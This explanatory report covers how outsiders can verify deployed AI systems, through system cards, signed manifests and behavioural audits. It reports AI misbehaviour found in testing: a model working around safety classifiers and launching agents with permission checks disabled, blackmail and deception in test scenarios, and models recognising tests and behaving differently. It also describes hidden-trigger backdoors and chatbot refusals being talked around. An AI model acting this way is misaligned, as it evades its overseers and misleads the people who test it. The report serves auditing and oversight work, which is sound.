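# Software methods for inspecting and disclosing what deployed AI systems do

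## Deployed AI systems and the claims made about them

People ask AI systems about their health, contracts and debts, and companies use these systems to screen borrowers and job applicants. Hardly any of the people affected can see what produces the answers. The company running a system can swap the model, rewrite its instructions or tighten the rules that block certain replies while the interface looks the same. Researchers and companies have developed software methods that let outsiders find out what a system does, or let a company demonstrate something about its system without revealing trade secrets.

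Most of the systems this report covers are built around a large language model, a program that uses billions of learned numbers, called weights, to generate text in small pieces called tokens. The *deployed system* is everything that produces an answer: the model's weights, standing instructions, sampling settings, filters, routing and tools. The *provider* is the company that runs the deployed system, whether or not it trained the model. An *auditor* is anyone outside the provider's control who checks a claim about the system.

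### One request, step by step

Suppose a lender rents a hosted assistant from a provider to answer customers' questions and decide on small loans. An applicant with an irregular income asks it for €5,000.

A request first goes to a router, software that picks the model to handle it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* described the ChatGPT of 2025 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them, with "mini" models taking over once a user hit a usage limit. OpenAI kept retraining the router on live signals, so its choices could change over time. That September, the company also began testing a system that sent single messages on emotional topics to other models. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, according to a statement by its head, Nick Turley, reproduced by the developer Simon Willison (2025); the news site The Decoder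 reported that users got no notice otherwise. OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users but kept it for Plus and Pro subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, so routing came to depend on a user's subscription. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026) describes research routers that use queue lengths and recent delays, so the choice of model can also depend on when a request arrives.

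Next the system puts a system prompt in front of the applicant's words. This is a set of standing instructions that the applicant normally never sees. A single line in it can affect the model's performance. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code, its programming assistant, to use at most 25 words between tool calls and about 100 in final responses. Weeks of internal testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line four days after adding it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists two more changes from that spring. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model works before answering, and announced this inside the product. A bug had also been deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions. None of the three changes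 affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model directly, so an auditor testing there would not have detected them.

Then the model itself runs. The provider may have updated it since the lender last tested it. *RADE* (2026) lists silent updates that change already validated behaviour as one of the ways a fluent answer goes wrong. The provider may also have quantised the model, storing its numbers at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. Serving a different or altered model under the claimed model's name is called *model substitution*.

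At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and separate code draws one at random. Anthropic's code draws only from the most probable tokens, which together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in this code in August 2025 that sometimes discarded the most probable token. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Users were unlikely to diagnose the fault, because random sampling produces varying answers even when the code works correctly.

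A filter often checks the result. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) writes the combination as one formula. Let x be the request, y the model's draft and r the response that reaches the user:

p(r | x) = Σ_y p(y | x) · p(r | x, y)

The first factor is the model. The second is the filter, which passes the draft on (r = y) with the probability that a guard model labels it safe, and otherwise substitutes a fixed refusal. An outsider sees only samples of r, so a cautious model can look much the same as a reckless one behind a strict filter.

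Two products can use the same weights but have different filters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 states that both have the same weights, and that Fable, the public version, adds safeguards. Classifiers check every request to Fable, and flagged requests in several areas go to an older Opus model instead. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that Anthropic's apps show a notice when the switch happens and a label naming the model that answered. Companies using the API have to set up the switching themselves. API responses mark the point of the switch, but Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* notes that later turns sent directly to the fallback model don't have this marker.

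Anthropic first planned to have Fable answer requests about building frontier language models less effectively, without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage describing this plan, including its estimate that about 0.03% of traffic would be affected. After researchers protested, Anthropic replaced the plan with a visible switch. At 0.03%, an auditor randomly sampling ordinary traffic would need about 10,000 requests for a 95% chance of including at least one that the safeguard affected.

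Finally, the assistant may use tools to look up a credit file, search the lender's policy documents or call other models, and the provider can replace any of these tools with a cheaper one. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this tool downgrade in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*. They also found that OpenAI's reasoning models of the time produced between 25 and 46 hidden tokens for each visible one, all billed to the customer. Providers hide this text partly because rivals could copy a model from its reasoning. The customer sees only the request, the final answer and whatever token counts the provider reports.

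### Verifiable claims

A provider can respond to all this with assurances, but their value depends partly on their wording. In its account of the 2025 faults, Anthropic wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." An outsider could send the same questions at three in the morning and three in the afternoon, but could not tell from this sentence which measure of quality to use or how large a difference would count as a reduction. "The score on this test varies by less than one point between any two hours" would be a *verifiable claim*, meaning a statement precise enough that evidence available to an outsider can support or refute it.

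The term comes from Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report by more than fifty people from AI companies, universities and research institutes. AI companies had been publishing non-binding ethics principles, and outsiders could not check whether the companies followed them. The report proposed three kinds of mechanisms for checking. Institutional mechanisms shape people's incentives and make their conduct more visible, and include outside audits and rewards for reporting flaws. Hardware mechanisms concern physical computing resources, including trusted execution environments, which are isolated areas of a processor that protect a computation from the machine's operator. Software mechanisms involve "shaping and revealing the functionality of existing AI systems".

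Brundage and colleagues singled out three software methods. *Audit trails* are traceable logs of how people built a system and what it did in operation, comparable to an aircraft's flight recorder. *Interpretability* is research into how and why a model produces its outputs. *Privacy-preserving machine learning* trains and runs models while protecting the data or the model. The report considered the possibility that a cloud service might run a weaker model than it advertised, but treated this as a matter for hardware. It also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification would not make companies behave responsibly unless government agencies and standards bodies also aligned their incentives.

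Return to the lender. Its provider makes five claims about the assistant:

1. The named model answers every request.
2. The assistant's error and bias rates stay under a stated bound.
3. The assistant has no concealed objective.
4. The system records every decision.
5. The provider's staff do not read customers' data.

These claims sound similar in marketing but need different kinds of checks. A single substituted answer refutes the first claim, but checking more answers can never fully prove it. The second is about rates, so a large enough sample can provide strong evidence, provided somebody has defined an error and specified which groups of applicants to compare. The third is that the model lacks some property, such as an undisclosed tendency to steer applicants towards costlier loans, and an auditor may not know what to look for. For the fourth, the entries in a log are poor evidence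 that none are missing. The fifth concerns what employees do, and its wording can again be ambiguous. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer who promises privacy may mean a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which uses statistical noise to hide individuals, while customers understand privacy differently.

### What an auditor can see

With *black-box access*, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. *White-box access* lets the auditor inspect the weights and the *activations*, the lists of numbers a model computes internally while processing text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds *outside-the-box access*, which covers documentation, code, data and the findings of the company's own tests. They argue that white-box access allows stronger attacks on the model and a more thorough interpretation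 of it, and that auditors should disclose what access they had because readers need to know this to interpret the results.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit because queries yield concrete evidence about the specific system under examination. That seems right, but the paper also calls the results "guaranteed to be faithful" to the system's behaviour in practice, which is too strong. The Claude Code faults of 2026 degraded the product but not the API, so an audit that queried the API would have missed them. A provider that recognises an auditor's account can also send the auditor's requests to a better model. Black-box evidence therefore covers only the path that the auditor's requests took at the time. White-box access has a similar weakness, because the weights a provider hands over for inspection may not be the ones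 that serve the public.

### How a claim can be false

The provider may be mistaken. On August 5, 2025, 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A user whose request had reached the wrong server tended to return to it, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing, and the complaints contradicted one another. Anthropic admits that its tests missed the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated errors. Its privacy controls also kept engineers from reading many of the conversations they needed to find the bugs. For the lender, this means that keeping the fifth claim true can make it harder to keep the second one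 true.

Or the provider may cheat by charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in use across 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of the services. Eleven endpoints failed an identity test, and three more deviated substantially from the official model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. These results show that a buyer can pay for a named model and get answers that model would not have given. Zhang and colleagues say the results do not establish intent, and they do not extend them to the other 14 services. The results are also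 not evidence about large providers selling their own models.

Which methods are useful depends on whether the deployer is honest. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for overseeing AI systems in operation and found that fifteen already had commercial technology behind them. They are ready for use only if the company deploying the model cooperates, and Ansari judged none of the twenty adequate against a state-level deployer with high capabilities. These are one researcher's ratings, and a second rater checked seven of them, but the difference between the two cases is wide.

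The remaining possibility is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently as a result. In its 2026 system card, Anthropic describes the rates of such awareness in Mythos 5 as "significant, and not always verbalized", so reading the model's written reasoning will not catch every case. The software around the lender's assistant could work correctly and the provider could report its test results truthfully, yet the provider could still be wrong about how the assistant treats real applicants. Proof that the right weights were running would not rule this out, because the same weights can behave differently in tests and in use.

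### Hypothesis tests and hashes

Much of the evidence about deployed systems is statistical and rests on hypothesis tests. The auditor starts from a *null hypothesis*, a statement that is kept unless the data make it hard to believe. Suppose the provider claims an error rate of at most 2%, and the auditor submits 500 loan applications with known correct answers. At a true rate of exactly 2%, the expected number of errors is 10, but the actual number will vary by chance, so the auditor decides in advance to reject the claim at 16 errors or more. A system with a true rate of 2% reaches 16 just under 5% of the time. Rejecting the claim for such a system is a *false positive*, and an auditor who repeats the test every month should expect to make this mistake in roughly one month in twenty. The test's *power* is its chance of catching a false claim. If the true rate is 4%, the power is about 85%.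 If it is 3%, the power is only about 43%, so the auditor will more often than not miss a system whose error rate is one and a half times the claimed maximum. Passing a test therefore means little unless its power against the failure that matters is known. Testing more applications would raise the power.

The other tool is the *cryptographic hash*, a function that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long in the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing one digit of one weight gives a completely different fingerprint. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same fingerprint or to recover an unknown file from its fingerprint. A provider can therefore use a hash as a *commitment*. It publishes its model's fingerprint in January and keeps the model secret. In June it shows the model to an auditor,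 who computes the fingerprint again, and a match shows that it is the same file. If an outsider could guess the content, such as a loan decision that is either yes or no, the provider must add a long random number before hashing and reveal it later. Otherwise anyone could hash both possibilities and compare the results with the published fingerprint. A quantised copy of the model has an unrelated fingerprint even if its answers are almost identical, and a match does not show whether the provider ever used that file to answer an applicant.

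## What providers publish about a running system

The longest document a provider publishes about a model is usually the *system card*, a report released alongside the model that describes the tests the developer ran, the results and why the developer judged the release safe. Anthropic's cards from 2026 are 200 to 320 pages long. Nearly all of those pages describe how the model behaves, and few describe how the company built it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as undisclosed.

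Some providers also publish system prompts. Anthropic posts dated copies of the prompts behind its Claude apps. xAI began posting the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit had made Grok bring up South African racial politics in unrelated conversations. A published prompt applies only to the product that uses it. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did, and that updates to the claude.ai prompt had largely dealt with the problem. A company that uses the same model through the API supplies its own prompt, so it does not get these updates.

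Change logs list what a provider altered and when. They are most useful alongside a versioning protocol, which sets out which changes get a new version name and how long old versions stay available. Without such a protocol, a reader can't tell whether a model has changed while keeping the same name.

Companies that call a model through an API also receive a few fields with each answer, typically the model's name, the token counts and the reason the text stopped. In 2023 OpenAI added a field called `system_fingerprint` so that developers could notice changes in the configuration behind a model. OpenAI assigns this label, and nobody outside the company can recompute it. These fields are the only disclosures tied to an individual answer, so the lender should keep them. But the provider's server fills them in, and it can substitute a cheaper model while still returning the expensive model's name.

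### One system card, statement by statement

Anthropic's card dated September 1, 2026, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the successors to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Like their predecessors, the two models differ only in their safeguards and in who may use them.

An outsider with an account can check some of the card. Anthropic gives the model's knowledge cutoff as June 2026, which anyone can test by switching off web search and asking about events from the months before and after. Anthropic also writes that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch. To test this, an outsider would need Fable 5 responses saved in June to compare with Fable 5.1's responses to the same harmless requests, because Fable 5's safeguards may have changed since launch.

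Website owners can check the claim that Anthropic's crawler, ClaudeBot, respects robots.txt, the file that lists what crawlers should not access on a site, by comparing the file with their server logs. This check covers only visits in which a crawler gives its real name. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the network company Cloudflare documented undeclared crawlers from the search company Perplexity, which used generic names to get around blocks.

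Other statements depend on records that only Anthropic holds. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic puts these cases at "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions". To support a rate that low with 95% confidence, an outsider would need about 30,000 completions from Anthropic's internal use, with no such case among them. Even someone with the logs would want to know how many cases the monitoring misses. Outsiders also can't check the claim that Fable and Mythos have identical weights, although an auditor with both sets of files could do so by hashing them.

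Outside testers can check the parts of a card that describe their own work. Anthropic writes that findings by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic's view of the model's ability to automate AI research. METR could publicly object if this misrepresented its findings. Anthropic amended its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview one day after publication, partly to match the latest report from Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model. The amendment also removed a quotation from an older model that Anthropic had misattributed to Mythos Preview. Few outsiders could have caught that error, because only selected partners had access to Mythos Preview.

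Some published statements give a checker almost nothing to test. "We conduct due diligence on the training data we use" names no standard, so only proof that Anthropic did nothing at all could refute it. An insider, at least, could check a statement such as "We removed every document on this list". Risk ratings have a similar problem. The June card for Fable 5 rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its detailed section. A careful reader could spot the conflict but couldn't tell which rating Anthropic meant until it corrected the summary 16 days later. In the September card, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

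### How much companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each sufficient disclosure. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices. Seven did, and the researchers compiled public information on the other six with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised scores by almost ten points on average, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding.

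Companies scored an average of about 41 out of 100 in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, and Wan and colleagues interpret the fall as a loss of transparency. The scores alone are weak evidence for that, since only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new and the researchers had made several others stricter. The drop in participation is better evidence, as 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. Some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously published. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

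All 13 companies publish a change log, but six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, don't disclose a versioning protocol. The index also has indicators for quantisation and system prompts, though a company earns the system prompt point by publishing the default prompt for a single channel. No company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so readers of a system card can't tell how far a high benchmark score reflects questions the model had already seen.

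Agents, meaning systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision, have less documentation. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of public information on each of 30 agents available at the end of 2025. Eight of the 45 concerned safety, and they found nothing for 135 of the 240 safety entries across the 30 agents. Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 agents, and 23 agents had no information about third-party testing. Agents sold to businesses, the group closest to the lender's assistant, lacked 66% of the safety information, compared with 44% for chat products. The companies building these agents mostly use models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and a system card for the model doesn't cover the prompts, tools and permissions that another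 company adds.

Both indices count disclosures whether or not they are true, so a company could raise its score in either one by publishing something false. Staufer and colleagues ran no experiments on the agents.

### What the law requires companies to publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. When they release a new model of this size, or a substantially modified version of an existing one, they must publish a transparency report with details such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, describe how far outside evaluators took part, and publish a separate framework explaining how they manage such risks. A system card can serve as the transparency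 report. The law allows redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

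Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories complete a standard documentation form for each model, give it to the EU's AI Office on request and share parts of it with companies that build on the model. The code encourages them to consider publishing the form but does not require it. For models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Act itself requires companies to publish a summary of each model's training data, whether or not they have signed the code. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models since August 2026.

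Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) criticises this shift towards disclosure "behind closed doors", on the grounds that private disclosure cannot by itself earn public trust. A more basic problem for the lender's applicants is that, as Ansari points out, rules based on training compute regulate the trained model but not how companies run it afterwards. None of the publication duties above covers the system prompt or the quantised copy used to answer customers, and a model with either one edited would probably not count as substantially modified in California.

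### Tying a document to a version

A system card describes a model at one moment. Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card on the final "snapshots", the model's weights at the end of training. The system around the weights can change within days. Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's help with frontier AI research without telling users. It dropped the plan, rewrote the relevant parts of the card two days after publishing it, and recorded the edit in the changelog. Anthropic had originally written that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". It replaced that passage, but a copy survives in a reader's comment on the forum Hacker News.

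Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that changes like these can make an accurate audit finding misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail, which requires some way of detecting the change.

A *signed manifest* could provide it. Suppose the provider publishes a card D about a system with weights W, system prompt P and configuration C, which includes the sampling settings, filters, routing rules and tools. The provider adds secret random numbers, r₁ and r₂, so that nobody can confirm a guess at a short prompt, and uses a hash function H to compute:

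m = (version, date, H(W), H(P, r₁), H(C, r₂), H(D))

The provider then signs m with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed m and that nobody has altered it since. Finally, the provider adds the signed manifest to a public log designed so that deleting or rewriting an old entry can be detected.

A reader can hash the card and compare the result with H(D), which exposes any unannounced edit to the document. If the provider changes the system prompt a week later, it has to add a new entry with a different prompt hash and the same weights hash. The reader learns that the card's test results came from an earlier prompt, without learning what the new one contains. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement can get P and r₁ from the provider and check the prompt against its hash.

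Much of the software needed for this already exists. Sigstore, an open-source project, provides signatures and a public log for software, and in 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool that applies it to model files. Covering a whole deployed system is harder. A quantised copy of a model needs its own hash, and a router needs a new entry each time the provider retrains it. Another company's tools can change without the provider's knowledge, so the provider can do little more than name them in the manifest.

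Even a complete manifest does not show that the listed version answers requests. The provider computes the hashes from stored files, so it can keep those files, run a cheaper model and attach the manifest's version number to every answer. The signature would still be valid and every hash would still match. Signing each answer would not solve this either. Of the 30 agents Staufer and colleagues examined, they found only ChatGPT Agent signing its requests to websites. A website can use that signature to confirm where a request came from, but not which model wrote it. Signed answers would still help a loan applicant who later found evidence of substitution, because the provider could not deny having named the wrong version. That evidence would have to come from the answers, from rerunning the computation or from the machine that performed it.

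### Reasons for withholding details

One company that declined to take part in the transparency index told Wan and colleagues that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third argued that this type of transparency was inappropriate for companies focused on business customers, but the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

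Commercial and legal worries are more serious. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, that companies regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage, and that publishing risks could expose them to more lawsuits. They reply that practice varies too much between companies for these pressures to be the full explanation, and that IBM earned every point for data, computing and cost. IBM's example is weaker than it looks because the company estimates that its Granite 3 8B model cost only about $10 million to build, and a rival would learn far less of value from its details than from those of a frontier model.

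Providers also argue that details about safeguards would help attackers. Wan and colleagues respond that eight of the 13 companies disclose how they protect their model weights from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which both cite security as a reason for withholding other things. This shows that a general description can be safe to publish, but it doesn't settle whether a filter's exact rules are too, since an attacker could study them for gaps.

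Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential and that most readers could not interpret them. They propose that independent auditors examine the material and publish their conclusions. A manifest suits this arrangement because the provider can commit to a prompt or filter by publishing its hash, without revealing the text. The lender's applicants still could not tell from the hash whether the hidden prompt treats people with irregular incomes fairly. To find that out, someone independent has to read the prompt and test the system that uses it.

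## Testing a system through its inputs and outputs

In a behavioural audit, the auditor sends inputs to a system, records the outputs and judges them. This requires only black-box access, so a journalist, a regulator or a rejected applicant can do it without the provider's help.

### The steps of an audit

The lender's second claim is that the assistant's error rate stays under a stated bound. To test this, the auditor first has to define an error precisely enough that two people would score the same answer the same way. "States an interest rate, fee or deadline that differs from the lender's current price list" is precise enough, while "gives wrong information about loans" is too vague. Brundage and colleagues, in their proposal for frontier AI auditing, want auditors to be able to choose such measures themselves, because a company could pick one on which it already does well.

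The auditor then defines the range of expected use by customer, language, channel and conversation length. The audit's result applies only within that range. Ideally, the auditor would draw a random sample from the lender's real traffic. Outside auditors rarely have access to that traffic, so they write their own questions, recruit volunteers or collect popular web searches.

The mix of questions matters as much as their number. Suppose questions about missed payments are 5% of real traffic, but the auditor makes them half of the sample because mistakes on them do the most harm. The assistant gets 10% of these questions wrong and 2% of the others. The error rate is 6% in the sample, but weighted by real traffic it is 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%.

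People, fixed rules or another model can score the answers, and a second scorer should score some of them again to show how often the two agree. The auditor then reports a 95% confidence interval along with the estimated error rate. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time. With 30 errors in a random sample of 1,000, the estimate is 3% and the interval runs from about 2.1% to 4.3%. This result counts against a claimed maximum of 2%, but it can't settle whether the rate is below 4%.

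### When no failures turn up

A clean result also has an interval. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent trials all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the rate at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a system has no failures in n independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

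After 3,000 trials without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. If the system handles a million requests a day, that means up to 1,000 failures daily. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take three million trials without a failure.

The bound applies only if the trials are independent. An auditor might reach 3,000 trials by sending 300 questions ten times each. If the ten answers to each question always pass or fail together, the audit has only 300 independent trials, and the bound rises to 1%.

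### Comparing groups of applicants

For claims about bias, the auditor compares outcomes between groups. The simplest measure is the *statistical parity difference*:

SPD = P(approved | group A) − P(approved | group B)

Suppose the lender's assistant approves 90 of 200 applicants with irregular incomes (45%) and 120 of 200 with regular salaries (60%). The approval rate for irregular incomes is 15 percentage points lower, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 25 points lower, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

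The number doesn't show why the gap exists. Split the same applicants by how much they already owe:

| | Irregular income | Regular salary |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 48 of 60 approved (80%) | 96 of 120 approved (80%) |
| High debt | 42 of 140 approved (30%) | 24 of 80 approved (30%) |

At each level of debt, the assistant approves both groups at the same rate. The 15-point gap arises entirely because a larger share of applicants with irregular incomes are heavily in debt. Whether that makes the gap acceptable is a question of lending policy and can't be determined from the formula. A difference of zero can also hide unequal treatment of similar people. An auditor can look for unequal treatment more directly by submitting each application twice and changing only the income pattern.

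### Seven chatbots and the US midterms

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026), from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, describes an audit that illustrates these choices. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit hired the consultancy Dewey Digital to question ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Dewey Digital took its questions from Google's most popular autocomplete suggestions and kept the exact wording. By late October it had collected 151,872 answers about 63 closely contested races.

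In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. By a narrower measure, 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or voting on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated on about one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Across all types of question, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

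Innovating for the Public Good reports these rates without confidence intervals or the size of the October sample. These omissions matter most for the figures on single products. A rate of one in three has a confidence interval of roughly 23% to 46% with 60 answers, and 30% to 37% with 600. Autocomplete suggestions are a sensible stand-in for what voters want to know, although people may phrase chatbot questions differently from web searches.

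McQue (2026) covered the audit for the US broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, and the companies responded. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the dispute. Anthropic's spokesperson, Michael Aciman, objected that part of the research had used the API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit answered that it had compared Claude's API and web responses internally and found them similar.

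Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle. Aciman also said that Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve its responses to people asking for voting advice, and such changes don't affect the API. But the change concerned advice on whom to vote for, while the disputed errors were about deadlines and procedures. Publishing the answers that Claude.ai and the API give to the same questions would settle the dispute. Until then, the API results are still evidence about the API, and they may even be more relevant to a company like the lender, whose assistant runs through it.

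*AI doesn't have all the answers* (2024), a Los Angeles Times article by the researchers who ran an earlier election test, reports that they used developer interfaces, which don't always give the same answers as the web versions. Their experts rated half of the responses inaccurate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections. The two rates differ partly because the testers asked different questions and scored the answers differently, so the difference is not evidence of a trend.

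NPR also ran its own small test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races while posing as three different voters. All five declined at first. NPR got past most of the refusals by saying that the user was in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and conservative voters. An audit that stopped after one message would have recorded only refusals. OpenAI replied that the experiment set out to elicit a particular response and did not represent how most voters use ChatGPT. The test showed that the refusals were easy to get around, but it did not estimate how often voters do so.

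### Models that test other models

Following up an answer this way takes a person's time, and researchers now give much of the work to automated investigators. Anthropic released the best-known one, Petri, in October 2025. Anthropic describes it as an agent that tests a target system through conversations with simulated users and tools, then scores and summarises the target's behaviour.

For the lender, a researcher might write a short instruction such as "find out whether the assistant hides fees when its instructions reward selling more expensive loans". An auditor model then invents a system prompt for the lender's assistant, plays the customer, and fabricates the results when the assistant looks up a credit file. If an approach doesn't work, the auditor can go back several turns and try another. A judge model reads the finished conversation and scores it.

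The scoring instructions in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) penalize an auditor for hinting to an autonomous agent that it should misbehave, because the researchers want to know what the agent does unprompted. The instructions do permit retries, and even let the auditor write text as if the target had produced it.

The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reports that Petri's first trial covered 14 leading models and found deception among other problems. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* added 70 scenarios in January 2026. In a later release, Anthropic connected Petri to Bloom, a tool that examines one chosen behaviour in depth, and handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs.

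An automated investigator is better at finding failures than at measuring how common they are. It searches for failures and retries until it finds one, so its success rate is a poor estimate of how often ordinary customers encounter them. A search that finds no failures is also hard to interpret, because the investigator may have been too weak to find them. Researchers measure how weak an investigator is by testing it on AuditBench, a collection of models with deliberately planted behaviours.

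*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that what an auditor model elicits can change with the background material researchers give it, such as transcripts. Most combinations of behaviour, model pair and material had 20 runs each. Even if none of a combination's 20 runs showed a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 14%.

### Systems that behave well only when tested

All these methods are limited to what the auditor sampled. In the voting audit, 32% of Spanish-language voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An audit in English alone would have missed this difference. Similarly, Anthropic reported substantial progress on scenarios in which its earlier models had resorted to blackmail. It then wrote a wider range of simulated workplaces, ran models through them with Petri and again found concerning behaviour.

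Random sampling is very unlikely to find a deliberate trigger. If the lender's assistant recommended costlier loans only to customers who entered a certain eight-character code made of lower-case letters and digits, there would be about 2.8 trillion possible codes. Testing them all at a million a day would take more than 7,000 years.

A system can also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour in response. In the best-known precedent, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States from the 2009 model year with software that recognised official emissions tests. The US Environmental Protection Agency reported in September 2015 that the software monitored the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. In a laboratory test, the car runs on rollers and nobody steers. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the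 emissions controls fully. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

The cars passed their official tests for years. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy between laboratory and road emissions by fitting portable instruments to cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Another 3,000 laboratory runs would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain, because the rule of three applies only to the conditions sampled.

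Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to detect tests. An AI provider could cheat in a similar way by sending an auditor's requests to a better model. But a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because developers train it on huge amounts of text, including descriptions of AI tests, and then on artificial tasks. This evaluation awareness makes an audit misleading only if it also changes the model's behaviour.

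Tests often contain obvious clues that they are tests. Simulated companies have generic names, their files contain only what the scenario requires, and a temptation appears at just the right moment. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. Given one test transcript and one real one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a lot since then, so 83% is probably too low for current ones.

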